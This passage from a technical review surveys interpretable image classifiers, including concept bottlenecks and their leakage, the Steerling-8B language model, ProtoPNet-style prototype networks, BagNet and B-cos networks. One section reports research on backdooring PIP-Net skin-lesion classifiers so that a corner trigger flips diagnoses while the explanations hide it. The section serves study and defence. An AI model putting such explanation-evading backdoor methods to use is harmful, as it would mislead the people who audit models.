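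For a photograph of a ship in dry dock, the concept part gives "hull" 0.9 and "water" 0, but it mistakes the portholes for wheels and gives "wheels" 0.9. The products of weights and scores are 3.6, 0 and −2.7, and with the constant they add up to −1.1, so the classifier rejects the ship. These products are the local explanation, and the −2.7 shows that the "wheels" score caused the rejection. A person who sees no wheels can set that score to 0, which raises the logit by exactly 2.7, to 1.6, and changes the label to "ship".

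All of this is exact, but it covers only the step from the concept scores to the logit. If $g$ had learned to recognise hulls partly by the water around them, water would affect the logit through the hull score, and the weights wouldn't show it.

### Knee X-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues tried the design on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs. The other was to name the species in 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird, using 112 concepts such as wing color.

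They trained the bottlenecks in three ways. Joint training minimises both losses at once. Sequential training fits $g$ first and then fits $f$ to the scores that $g$ produces. Independent training fits $f$ to the true concept labels and connects it to $g$ afterwards.

| Training | X-ray grade, typical error | Bird species, share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
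| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on X-rays, but reduced it by a few percentage points on birds. Koh and colleagues then simulated help from a radiologist by replacing predicted concepts with their true values. Correcting two concepts cut the X-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

Corrections don't always help. When $\lambda$ was 0.01 instead of 1, the joint X-ray model's scores matched the concepts less well, and corrections made its grades slightly worse. Corrections also helped less when $f$ was linear, the version people can read, than when it was a small neural network. Koh and colleagues could not explain this difference.

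The reported gains from correcting bird concepts are overstated. All birds of a species got the same concept labels, chosen by majority vote, so each correction gives information about the species even if the bird in the photograph is unusual.

In another test, each species appeared against one type of background during training and a different one during testing. A standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, and a joint bottleneck misclassified 48.2%. Several species share each concept, so each concept appears against more backgrounds in training, and the bottleneck is less likely to associate it with any one of them. But the bottleneck's concept error rate was about twice its rate on the ordinary photographs (6.9% against 3.1%), so its concept scores probably still depended partly on the background.

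### Scores that carry more than their names

A concept is either present or absent, but its score can take any value in between, so it can also carry other information. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose $g$ scores hulls at 0.95 when there is water around them and at 0.85 when there isn't. Both scores mean "hull present", so concept accuracy is perfect, yet $f$ can use the difference to detect whether the photograph shows water.

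Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that concept scores can carry information about a task even when the concept labels carry none. The task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, and the concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both labels were always "no" and a classifier using them could only guess. They trained the concept predictor $g$ without reference to the odd-even task. A second network, trained on the scores from $g$, classified 69% of digits correctly as odd or even.

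The scores still varied slightly between images, and this variation followed the main direction in which the images differ. The score for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along that direction, and that position alone is enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time. The dataset contained no 4s or 5s, yet someone reading the bottleneck's explanations would conclude that being a 4 or a 5 mattered.

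Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment, the label was "yes" if at least two of three independent facts were true, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two of the facts. Those two facts settle the label only when they agree. With only their true values, the best possible AUC (the chance that a random "yes" case scores above a random "no" case, with ties counting half) is 0.875, because a quarter of such pairs tie. A jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999, so it must have passed information about the missing fact through the scores of the other two. Adding a spare unnamed unit didn't solve the problem, because the unit didn't consistently pick up the missing fact.

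Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found the same effect on the knee X-rays. They trained bottlenecks with one concept each. Models that received the concept's true value had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept, while joint bottlenecks, which received only a predicted value, had errors between 0.44 and 0.50. Since the joint bottlenecks did better, their predicted values must have contained information beyond the concept itself.

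Independent training limits the effect of leaked information because $f$ learns only from true concept labels and cannot pick up a hidden code. Margeloiu and colleagues thought it might be the only training method that works as intended. It was less accurate on birds than joint training, but part of that difference may come from joint training's use of leaked information.

Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 only partly prevents them from carrying information beyond the named concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the digits. With 112 yes-or-no concepts, there are $2^{112}$ possible patterns, far more than are needed to encode 200 species.

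### Measuring leakage, and whether to remove it

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes measures that two groups, Parisini and colleagues and Makonnen and colleagues, published in 2025. They use mutual information, written $I$, which is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $C_i$ be the true label of concept $i$ and $\hat C_i$ its score in the network. The concept leaks information about the class $Y$, or about another concept $C_j$, if

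$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y) \qquad \text{or} \qquad I(\hat C_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j).$$

The comparison with the true labels matters because some concepts are related. Black wings imply dark coloring, for example, and a score that reflects this relationship isn't leaking information.

In the digit experiment, the true labels carry no information about whether a digit is odd or even. An accuracy of 69% on a balanced two-way choice requires at least 0.11 bits of information out of a possible 1, so the two scores together leaked at least that much. For continuous scores, researchers can only estimate mutual information, so a small measured excess may be an error in the estimate.

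One proposed remedy forces the concept scores to be uncorrelated. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that this fails, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. If one score is −1, 0 or 1 equally often and another is its square, their correlation is zero even though the first determines the second. When the concepts ought to be independent, they recommended minimising mutual information directly. They also recommended asking experts to revise the concept list when the scores predict the class much better than the true concept labels do.

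Espinosa Zarlenga questions whether leakage should be removed at all. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and a classifier that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales will do badly unless it gets that information some other way. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training the model so that it also predicts well after somebody has corrected every concept. Extra information may then pass through, provided that corrections still work. Models trained this way can be both accurate and correctable despite leakage.

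I put less weight on a second argument in the same paper, that even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions if its concepts are incomplete.

In a bottleneck without leakage, the named concepts account for the whole prediction, even when the prediction is wrong because a relevant concept is missing. Whether leakage is acceptable depends on what the reader needs. A radiologist who wants accurate grades that respond to corrections can accept some leakage, but an auditor checking whether a model uses gender can't, because the leaked information could include gender.

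### Wing scores that respond to the whole bird

A concept score can also be correct when it depends on the wrong part of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues computed heat maps for the concept scores of bottleneck models trained on bird photographs. In their examples, the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg, after both joint and independent training. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) used layer-wise relevance propagation and found that the bird's eye was a common source of evidence. The map for "dagger-shaped bill" looked right in one photograph, but some other concepts depended on the same features, so that map alone would have been misleading.

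The bird labels give a good reason to expect this behavior, although heat maps can also be wrong and Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that existing methods might be badly suited to bottlenecks. If every bird of a species has the same concept labels, a network can recognise the species from any part of the bird and predict its usual wing pattern without examining the wing.

Results on chest X-rays support this explanation. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) reports that a model whose concept labels were the same for every image of a class produced very similar heat maps for all its concepts. More specific labels for each image therefore seem worth the effort.

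Replacing the water with sand, as in the earlier test of a concept's name, gives stronger evidence than a heat map. If this lowers the hull score from 0.9 to 0.5, the ship logit falls by 1.6 through a concept called "hull", and the classifier depends on water much more than the weight of 1 on "water" suggests.

### Doing without concept labels

Labelling every training image with 112 concepts is expensive. Label-free bottlenecks avoid this by using an image-and-text model such as CLIP to estimate which concepts an image contains. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that these classifiers still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks, and that they need concepts people can put into words and a pretrained model that covers the subject. These requirements rule out many specialised tasks. Label-free bottlenecks also lack the true labels that would be the easiest way to check whether a concept score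 is right.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses an image's caption as the bottleneck, and a text classifier predicts the class from the caption. The paper tests whether concepts affect the prediction by adding one leading concept of the correct class to each caption for images from the 20 classes that the classifier most often got wrong. Accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points across the datasets, for example from 60.6% to 72.8% on flowers. This shows that the text classifier responds to concepts, but not that the original captions were accurate. The test also requires knowing the correct class in order to choose which concept to add.

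Other label-free methods use sparse coding. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers $x$ and each concept name into another such list, which becomes a column of a dictionary $D$. The method looks for a few concepts that add up to the image:

$$\min_z \; \|x - Dz\|^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of nonzero entries in } z).$$

A common procedure picks the concept closest to $x$, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on what is left. It can explain a cat as "animal" plus a little "vehicle".

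*Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, 2026) prevents such combinations by arranging the concepts in a tree. The dictionary contains the difference between each concept and its parent. Suppose "animal" is (2, 0, 0), "mammal" is (2, 1, 0) and "cat" is (2, 1, 0.5). The dictionary contains (2, 0, 0) for "animal", (0, 1, 0) for what makes an animal a mammal, and (0, 0, 0.5) for what makes a mammal a cat. A photograph at (1.9, 1.1, 0.4) has coefficients of 0.95, 1.1 and 0.8 for these entries. The method searches for concepts that form a path down from the root, here animal, mammal, cat.

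Using differences also rules out empty explanations. If the dictionary contained the concepts themselves, the shortest explanation of a cat would be "cat". In the example, each difference is at right angles to its parent, so adding detail doesn't change the broader concept. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the method recovers the correct path if the embeddings satisfy certain geometric conditions and the true concepts form a path.

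On real photographs, the method recovered concepts more accurately than other sparse coding methods, and its classification accuracy was competitive. With few training examples, it outperformed every interpretable method in the comparison on both measures. But a path through a tree of categories always reads sensibly, even when it ends at the wrong animal, so its neatness makes the explanation plausible without showing that it is faithful. Such a path also has no obvious place for a cue such as water around a ship.

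### Steerling-8B

The largest test of named concepts so far is Steerling-8B, the language model with competitive accuracy mentioned earlier. Madsen and colleagues described it in August 2026. Most language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. Steerling-8B learns to restore hidden tokens, and it writes by filling in blocks of 64 blanks in any order. Choosing the token for a blank is a classification with about 100,000 classes.

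No suitable list of concepts existed, so the researchers had a language model attach short tags to passages from 6.6 million documents. They merged roughly 500 million tags into 33,732 named concepts and trained a smaller model to label the whole training text. For 34 concepts, people rated how well different names fitted the words typical of each concept's passages. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people averaged 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts scored 2.72 or less.

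An ordinary language model computes a list of numbers $h$, the hidden state, and multiplies it by a list of weights $W_y$ to get the logit of each token $y$. Steerling-8B first splits the hidden state into three parts:

$$h = k + u + \varepsilon, \qquad \ell_y = k^\top W_y + u^\top W_y + \varepsilon^\top W_y.$$

Here $k$ is a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts, $u$ is the same kind of sum for 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learned by itself, and $\varepsilon$ is the residual. The sum is exact, and each concept's contribution to a logit is a single product. After the later stages of training, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active for any one prediction. The parts that handle concepts make up about 4% of the model's parameters.

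To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues often replaced the predicted concepts with the true labels during training. To check the names, they had another language model rate how well each concept's name matched the tokens that the concept's direction promotes most. In trials with a smaller model, the average rating was about 3.7 out of 5 when they kept using true labels half the time and about 2.6 when they phased them out. The finished base model scored 3.77.

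The earlier figure of about 10% comes from seven benchmarks, on which Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% and the six comparison models averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. The gap was wider after training to follow instructions, with Steerling-8B averaging 33.6% on six benchmarks and the five comparison models about 45%. Because the other models used more computation, it is impossible to tell how much of either gap is due to the concepts. All of the comparison models also date from early 2025 or before, so the results provide little evidence of how an interpretable model would compare with the best small models of late 2026.

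### Which parts of the explanation are guaranteed

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if it meets five conditions. The model's builders set both the conditions and the thresholds, but the conditions are useful for working out what a bottleneck guarantees.

| Condition | Requirement | Bottleneck with a linear last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The concept scores take part in computing the output | Guaranteed by the design |
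| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of changing a score | Guaranteed by arithmetic |
| Validity | Training prepared the model for such changes | Depends on the training method |
| Interpretation | The names correctly describe what the scores encode | Not guaranteed |
| Coverage | The concepts account for at least a chosen share of the output | Complete, if nothing bypasses them |

Validity helps explain the results of the X-ray corrections. In independent training, $f$ is trained on the true concept values, so corrected values resemble its training inputs. In joint and sequential training, $f$ receives only predicted values. When Koh and colleagues corrected all ten concepts, the independent model had the lowest error.

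Steerling-8B had a similar weakness at first. Adding a concept's direction to the hidden state should make the model write about that concept, but after the main training run, roughly a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added them. The main run had not included such changes to the hidden state. Briefly training the model on them helped, and in a test on smaller training runs, this extra training reduced accuracy by almost nothing.

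Meeting the other four conditions doesn't make up for wrong concept names. If the odd-even classifier had a linear last layer and no bypass, its two concepts would account for every prediction completely and exactly, but their names, "is a 4" and "is a 5", would still be wrong.

### How much passes through the residual

Exactness means less when the decomposition includes a residual. Because $\varepsilon$ is whatever the concepts leave over, the three parts of Steerling-8B's hidden state always add up to $h$, and would do so even if the concept directions were random. In normal use, the output layer therefore receives the same numbers as it would without the split. The link between the concepts and the predictions comes from training, which pushed the unnamed concepts to reconstruct what the named ones missed and randomly dropped the residual so that the model couldn't rely on it.

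Madsen and colleagues add up the absolute sizes of the three contributions to a logit and calculate the share that comes from concepts. On average, that share was 87.6% for the base model and 89.3% after instruction training, with the rest coming from the residual.

Contributions can cancel, so those percentages are not shares of the logit. If the named concepts contribute +5, the unnamed ones −4 and the residual +1, the concepts' combined share is 90%, but the logit is 2, and removing the residual would halve it. The figure also counts named and unnamed concepts together, so a model could score 90% even if most of its predictions depended on concepts nobody has described.

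The residual seems to matter for accuracy. When Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller model without one, its concept share was 100% by definition, but its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts, was about 31% instead of 36%. Developers of image classifiers face the same choice when deciding whether to add a direct connection from the image to the class to make up for missing concepts. Koh and colleagues warn that such a connection may also carry information about the named concepts, in which case correcting a concept no longer has its full effect.

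A developer can measure how much the residual affects decisions by replacing it with its average over many photographs and counting how often the label changes, then doing the same for the unnamed concepts. If 3% of ship photographs change label, the named concepts explain nearly all of the decisions, provided their names are accurate. If 40% do, the list of named contributions omits much of what decides the class, even though the contributions it gives are exact.

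## Classifiers that compare an image with learned examples

A concept bottleneck needs a list of concepts and usually labels for them. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, which needs only class labels. It learns typical parts of each class from the training photographs and classifies a new photograph by how closely its parts match them. Its explanations are pairs of pictures, such as the head of the bird being classified beside the head of a bird from the training set.

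### From patches to a class score

ProtoPNet begins with the convolutional layers of an ordinary image network. For a bird photograph, these layers produce a 7 × 7 grid, and each position holds a list of numbers describing one patch of the photograph. A prototype is a list of the same length that belongs to one class. Chen and colleagues used ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species, 2,000 in total. The network classifies a photograph in four steps.

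1. Compute the squared distance $d^2$ between each prototype and each of the 49 patch descriptions.
2. Turn each distance into a similarity score, $s = \log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
3. Keep only the highest of the 49 scores for each prototype.
4. For each class, multiply these scores by the class's weights and add up the results to get the logit.

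A squared distance of 1 gives a score of about 0.7, and a squared distance of 0.01 gives about 4.6. For one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, that species' head prototype scored 6.499 and its wing prototype scored 4.392. If these were the only two prototypes and their weights were 1.2 and 1.0, the logit would be 7.80 + 4.39 = 12.19.

Training has three stages, which can repeat. The first adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together, drawing at least one patch of each photograph towards a prototype of the correct class and pushing all the photograph's patches away from the prototypes of other classes. The second replaces each prototype with the nearest patch description from a training photograph of the same class, so that the prototype, until then only a list of numbers, can be shown as part of a photograph. Chen and colleagues prove that if this moves the prototypes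 only slightly, correct and confident predictions stay the same. The third stage adjusts the weights and pushes those between a prototype and other classes towards zero, so that the network relies less on ruling species out.

Software shows where a prototype matched by enlarging the 7 × 7 map of scores to the size of the photograph and drawing a box around the highest values. Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six standard networks. Its accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points lower to 2.9 points higher than that of the same networks without prototypes.

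The prototypes and their weights are the global explanation, because they are the same for every photograph. The local explanation lists which prototypes matched one photograph, how strongly, and where.

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such networks, gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: the last layer is linear, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of the data. The first two follow from the design. If the wing score in the example fell by 2, the logit would fall by exactly 2. The third doesn't, yet readers rely on it whenever they look at the pictures. Each pair of pictures implies that the network scores the two patches as similar for reasons a person can see, and that the match comes from the marked place, but either claim can be false even when every number is correct.

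### Matches that people would not make

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether image parts that the network scores as similar also look similar to people. In one test, they added carefully chosen, barely visible noise to photographs, changing no color value by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the bird's head in the original photograph. After they added the noise, the prototype matched the bird's stomach with a higher score, and the network still identified the species correctly.

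They then tried this on 200 photographs, aiming to move the best match for at least one of the five strongest prototypes. They succeeded in 99.5% of the photographs for one network and 93.0% for another.

Noise designed for the purpose can fool almost any deep network, so the first experiment doesn't show that the matches on ordinary photographs are wrong. The second experiment is more worrying because something like it could happen by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the photographs of 100 of the 200 species, as if they had come from a different source, and trained three networks on the mixture. The networks correctly classified 80% to 82% of test photographs compressed in the same way, but only 45% to 50% of the original test photographs.

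Nothing had changed for the other 100 species. If accuracy was initially about equal for both groups, it must have dropped to roughly 10% to 20% for the species whose training photographs were compressed. The networks had evidently learned to use traces of compression, much as the horse classifier used the source tag. But their explanations still showed one bird part beside another, and nothing in the pictures pointed to compression.

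Even a faithful match doesn't show what the two patches have in common. Two yellow wing stripes may match because of their color, shape or texture. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) addresses this by adding an explanation of each learned prototype.

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, attacked the link between a prototype and its picture. They used ProtoViT, a later design that replaces the convolutional layers with a vision transformer and lets a prototype cover up to four patches. After training it on birds, they replaced every prototype with the closest match from a collection of car photographs and then adjusted the network further. The best version still recognised 85.7% of the birds, down from 87.2% with bird prototypes. The smallest network's accuracy fell more, from 84.5% to 77.8%. In one explanation,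 the strongest evidence for a seabird called the least auklet was that its eye resembled a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

Such a network can work because the last layer needs only numbers that help separate the classes. Distances to enough landmarks of any kind can fix a position on a map, and 2,000 car patches may serve as landmarks for birds. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the prototypes represent what their pictures show. The attack is weaker evidence about ordinary bird prototypes, which may well match for visible reasons. Some car patches also matched for visible reasons, since blue parts of birds tended to match blue parts of cars.

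### Why the box can be in the wrong place

The box is drawn as if each position in the 7 × 7 grid described only the matching part of the photograph. But as with CRAFT's enlarged maps, a position can depend on pixels far outside that part, because each convolutional layer mixes neighboring positions.

*Keep the Faith* (Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, 2023) uses a tiny network to prove that an enlarged map can highlight the wrong corner of an image. The input is a 3 × 3 image with a 1 at the top left and zeros elsewhere. The first layer shifts each value one step down and to the right, which moves the 1 to the center. The second layer applies the same shift but keeps only every other position, which leaves a 2 × 2 grid with the 1 at the bottom right. Enlarging this grid highlights the bottom right of the image, although only the top left had any effect.

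Nobody would train a network to do this, and real networks usually keep some information about location. In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured how much they keep. For each test photograph, they took the strongest prototype and drew its box. They then altered only the pixels outside the box, searching for changes that would weaken the match. If the match depended only on the pixels inside the box, its score would stay the same.

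The experiment tested four networks on images of birds. ProtoPool lets classes share prototypes, and TesNet measures similarity by projecting a patch description onto a prototype instead of using a distance. ProtoTree places one prototype at each branching point of a decision tree, and the strength of the image's match to that prototype determines which branch the image follows. In the table, "box moved" is the area covered by only one of the two boxes, old or new, as a share of the total area they cover together.

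| Network | Fall in match score | Box moved | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 27.7% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 81.6% | 75.8% |

These changes are the worst the search could find, so an ordinary change of background would probably have less effect, but pixels outside the box clearly affect the match. ProtoTree's match scores fell only a little, but its accuracy fell by 12 points, the largest drop of the four. When Sacha and colleagues rebuilt ProtoPNet on an older network in which each position depends on a smaller part of the image, the score fell by only 7.0%, which supports the explanation that mixing is the cause.

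The problem comes from the layers below the prototypes, so changing how a network uses its prototypes doesn't remove it. ProtoTree replaces the weighted sum with a tree but still compares prototypes with deep features. PIP-Net, another variant, has no replacement step. It computes how strongly each prototype is present at each position, keeps the highest value for each prototype, and adds up these values using non-negative weights. It also enlarges a map from a deep layer to show where a prototype was found. In their work on SIC, Wolf and colleagues conclude that the argument applies to both ProtoTree and PIP-Net.

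### Hiding a trigger from the explanation

Sacha and colleagues didn't test PIP-Net, but Baniecki and Biecek showed that an attacker can give it a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular trigger switches on. They took networks trained to tell benign from malignant skin lesions and trained them further on copies of the images that had a small patch in one corner and the opposite label. During this training, they penalized any change in the explanation.

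With the strongest version of PIP-Net, the trigger changed 91.0% of the diagnoses, while accuracy on normal images went from 87.6% to 87.5%. In the examples of successful attacks, the boxes didn't mark the trigger. A second attack dropped the requirement to preserve the explanation for images with the trigger. The network often presented convincing but misleading evidence for the new diagnosis, and the trigger worked on 97.3% of images. The attacks were harder on bone X-rays, where the first kind succeeded 75% to 84% of the time and lowered the accuracy of two of the three networks by about five points. The attacks also sometimes failed, with the box landing on the trigger.

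The attack can hide the trigger because the corner of the image influences positions elsewhere. If each position described only its own patch, a trigger in the corner could change the scores only near that corner, and any new evidence would appear there. Looking through the prototypes doesn't reveal the backdoor either, because the photographs that illustrate them contain no triggers.

The attacker needs control over training, so these results matter most to people who get a network from a supplier. Baniecki and Biecek suggest that concept bottlenecks would be harder to attack, because people can compare a named concept with the image, but they did not test this.

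### Whether prototypes help people spot mistakes

Wolf and colleagues cite several studies in which people found explanations by example the easiest to understand. Ease of understanding is a form of plausibility, and it doesn't guarantee that people can use the explanations to catch errors.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 950 participants in 19 studies, each with 50 people and one explanation method. In one task, participants saw a bird photograph with a prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species and tried to pick the right one, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. The last column of the table covers only photographs that the network had classified correctly.

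| Explanation | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right species picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. They were best at telling correct predictions from wrong ones with ProtoPNet, but even then they would be right only about 60% of the time if they judged equal numbers of each. With ProtoTree, they believed correct and wrong predictions almost equally often. They scored 86.5% on questions about a simple decision tree, so a misunderstanding of decision trees wasn't the reason.

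Participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the network's scores was only 0.06. For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues found no significant relationship in either task, but their reported p-values are consistent with a comparison of only about ten data points, too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

The studies simplified the explanations a good deal. For ProtoPNet, participants saw the matched patches without most of the technical details. ProtoTree's full tree has 511 branching points, but participants made only the last two decisions themselves. Someone who could see every score and weight might do better, or might be overwhelmed, as people were in the pilot studies. The participants were not bird experts, who might notice when a match makes no sense.

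People valued the explanations even though they did little to help them find errors. Averaged over all the studies, people said they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were at least 6.2 points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

### Repairs, and which claim each one restores

Some repairs are meant to make the network's similarity more like a person's. Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on images with added adversarial noise, which cut the success rate of their attack from 99.5% to 34.0% for one network and from 93.0% to 27.0% for the other. Accuracy on normal photographs also fell by about 20 points, to 56.3% and 58.8%. This training makes the first claim more reliable, but few users would accept such a large loss of accuracy.

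Their remedy for compression required much less work. They compressed each training image at random with a 50% chance, whatever its species, so compression no longer indicated the class. Accuracy was then between 74% and 78% on both versions of the test set, and the similarity scores changed less erratically, though they still changed somewhat. This restores the first claim for one known cue. A developer has to suspect a cue before removing it this way, and the next dataset may contain a different one.

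PIP-Net is designed to prevent bad matches more generally. Before learning the classes, it is trained to find the same prototypes in two altered versions of each image. This should make its prototypes less sensitive to the kinds of changes used in training. As the hidden triggers show, this training doesn't ensure that the second claim is true.

Baniecki and Biecek also cite 2025 work by Pach and colleagues that separates color from other visual features and aligns prototypes with parts of objects. Separating color helps with the first claim because a reader can see whether two wings matched by color. Aligning a prototype with a wing makes the prototype easier to interpret, but pixels outside the wing could still affect its score.

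Sacha and colleagues' own fix addresses the second claim. During training, the network processes each photograph twice, once whole and once with everything outside a prototype's box blacked out, and is penalized if the two maps of scores differ. They also cover random rectangles of the training images with gray or noise. With both changes, the drop in ProtoPNet's match score shrank from 23.7% to 1.7%, and accuracy on unaltered photographs stayed at 76.5%. The extra pass lengthened training by about 40%.

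This repair is the most convincing, because the test searches for harmful changes that the network never saw in training. The repair worked less well for ProtoPool, whose match scores still fell by 8.4% and whose boxes moved almost as much as before. It also does not address the first claim. A network could take all its evidence from inside the box and still match two patches because of compression.

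Wolf and colleagues instead keep the trained network and replace the box with a pixel-level map. Their method, ProtoPFaith, estimates Shapley values for the distance between a prototype and the image, giving each pixel a share of the match. It also requires a small design change, dropping the logarithm so that distances enter the weighted sum directly. The new maps showed that prototypes depended on most of the image, often including large parts of the background. For chest X-rays, ProtoPNet's boxes had placed almost all the prototypes in the background, while the new maps covered parts of the lungs.

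When Wolf and colleagues removed the pixels that each method ranked highest, removing ProtoPFaith's pixels changed the distances more than a thousand times as much as removing ProtoPNet's. This may be partly because removing scattered pixels damages an image more than removing one compact patch. ProtoPFaith also has the usual limits of Shapley values. It answers the second question better, but its answer is no longer a single compact patch. If a "head" prototype depends on the whole bird and some of the branch behind it, a crop of the head leaves out much of what the prototype depends on.

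Parchami-Araghi and colleagues note that recent work builds prototypes on B-cos networks. For any given input, such a network's computation is equivalent to multiplying the input by a single matrix, which should make it possible to calculate each pixel's contribution to a match exactly instead of estimating it. SIC also uses exact contributions but compares whole images, so it doesn't need to cut out a patch. Exact contributions support the second claim, but they don't establish that two images match for a reason people would recognise.

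A developer can check the two claims separately. Suppose a "hull" prototype with a weight of 1.2 scores 5 on a ship photograph, and the box surrounds the hull. To check the second claim, the developer replaces everything outside the box with a realistic dry dock. If the score falls to 3, the logit drops by 2.4 because of something outside the box. To check the first, the developer keeps the original scene and saves the photograph at a different compression level, then repaints the hull. If compression changes the score a lot and repainting hardly changes it, the prototype isn't responding to the hull's color, and the two pictures of hulls are less alike in the network's features than they look to the developer.

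## Networks that break each decision into exact input contributions

ProtoPNet's boxes can be in the wrong place because its convolutional layers mix neighboring positions. BagNet avoids this by limiting how far the mixing spreads. B-cos networks let it spread but restrict each layer's operations so that the computation for one image reduces to multiplying the image by a single matrix. Both designs split the logit into contributions from each part of the image without any estimation.

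### Scoring patches separately

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNet, a modified version of the standard image network ResNet-50. BagNet replaces many of ResNet-50's 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, so each position in its last layer depends on an image patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version. The network takes weighted sums of each patch's features to get one score per class, then averages each class's scores over all patches to get that class's logit.

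Suppose a ship photograph has 100 patches whose "ship" scores add up to 500, so the logit, their average, is 5. If the 30 patches of water account for 150 of the 500, water contributes 1.5 to the logit. Replacing the water with sand that scores 20 in total lowers the logit by 1.3 and doesn't change the scores of hull patches that don't overlap the altered area. If a developer changes several parts of the image that are more than one patch width apart, the combined effect on the logit is exactly the sum of the separate effects.

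The same property makes BagNet ignore how parts fit together. Brendel and Bethge note that an image of five loose wheels would give it more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

With 33-pixel patches, the correct class was among BagNet's top five answers for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With 17-pixel patches, it matched AlexNet's 80.5%. Small patches worked less well for telling dog breeds apart. In a comparison by Wolf and colleagues, the 17-pixel version classified 62.3% of dogs correctly, compared with 87.2% for a standard ResNet-50. BagNet is also slow, processing about 155 images per second compared with ResNet-50's 570.

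The highest-scoring patches revealed some shortcuts. BagNet often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people in the photographs hold the fish up. However, a deep network still computes each patch's score, so BagNet shows which patches contributed to a decision but not what within them mattered.

### One matrix for each image

Ye showed that, for any one input, a ReLU network without biases is equivalent to a matrix of effective weights. Most networks have biases, so their output is $W(x)\,x + b(x)$, where $b(x)$ is the biases' total contribution. This term is not attributed to any pixel, and it can be large. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) found that in some small networks it accounted for most of the difference between the two highest logits.

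Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, removed the biases and also changed the weighted sum. A B-cos unit computes

$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \hat w^\top x \;\cdot\; |\cos(x, \hat w)|^{B-1},$$

where $\hat w$ is the weight vector scaled to length 1, $\cos(x, \hat w)$ is the cosine of the angle between weight and input, and $B$ is a number that the developer chooses. With $B = 1$, this is an ordinary weighted sum. With a larger $B$, the output shrinks when the weight and the input point in different directions.

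Let $B = 2$ and $\hat w = (1, 0)$. The input (3, 4) has length 5, so the cosine of its angle with $\hat w$ is 3/5 = 0.6. The weighted sum is 3, and the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The dot product of the input and the effective weight (0.6, 0) is also 1.8.

| Input | Cosine | Effective weight | Contributions | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0) | 1.8 and 0 | 1.8 |
| (4, 3) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) | 3.2 and 0 | 3.2 |
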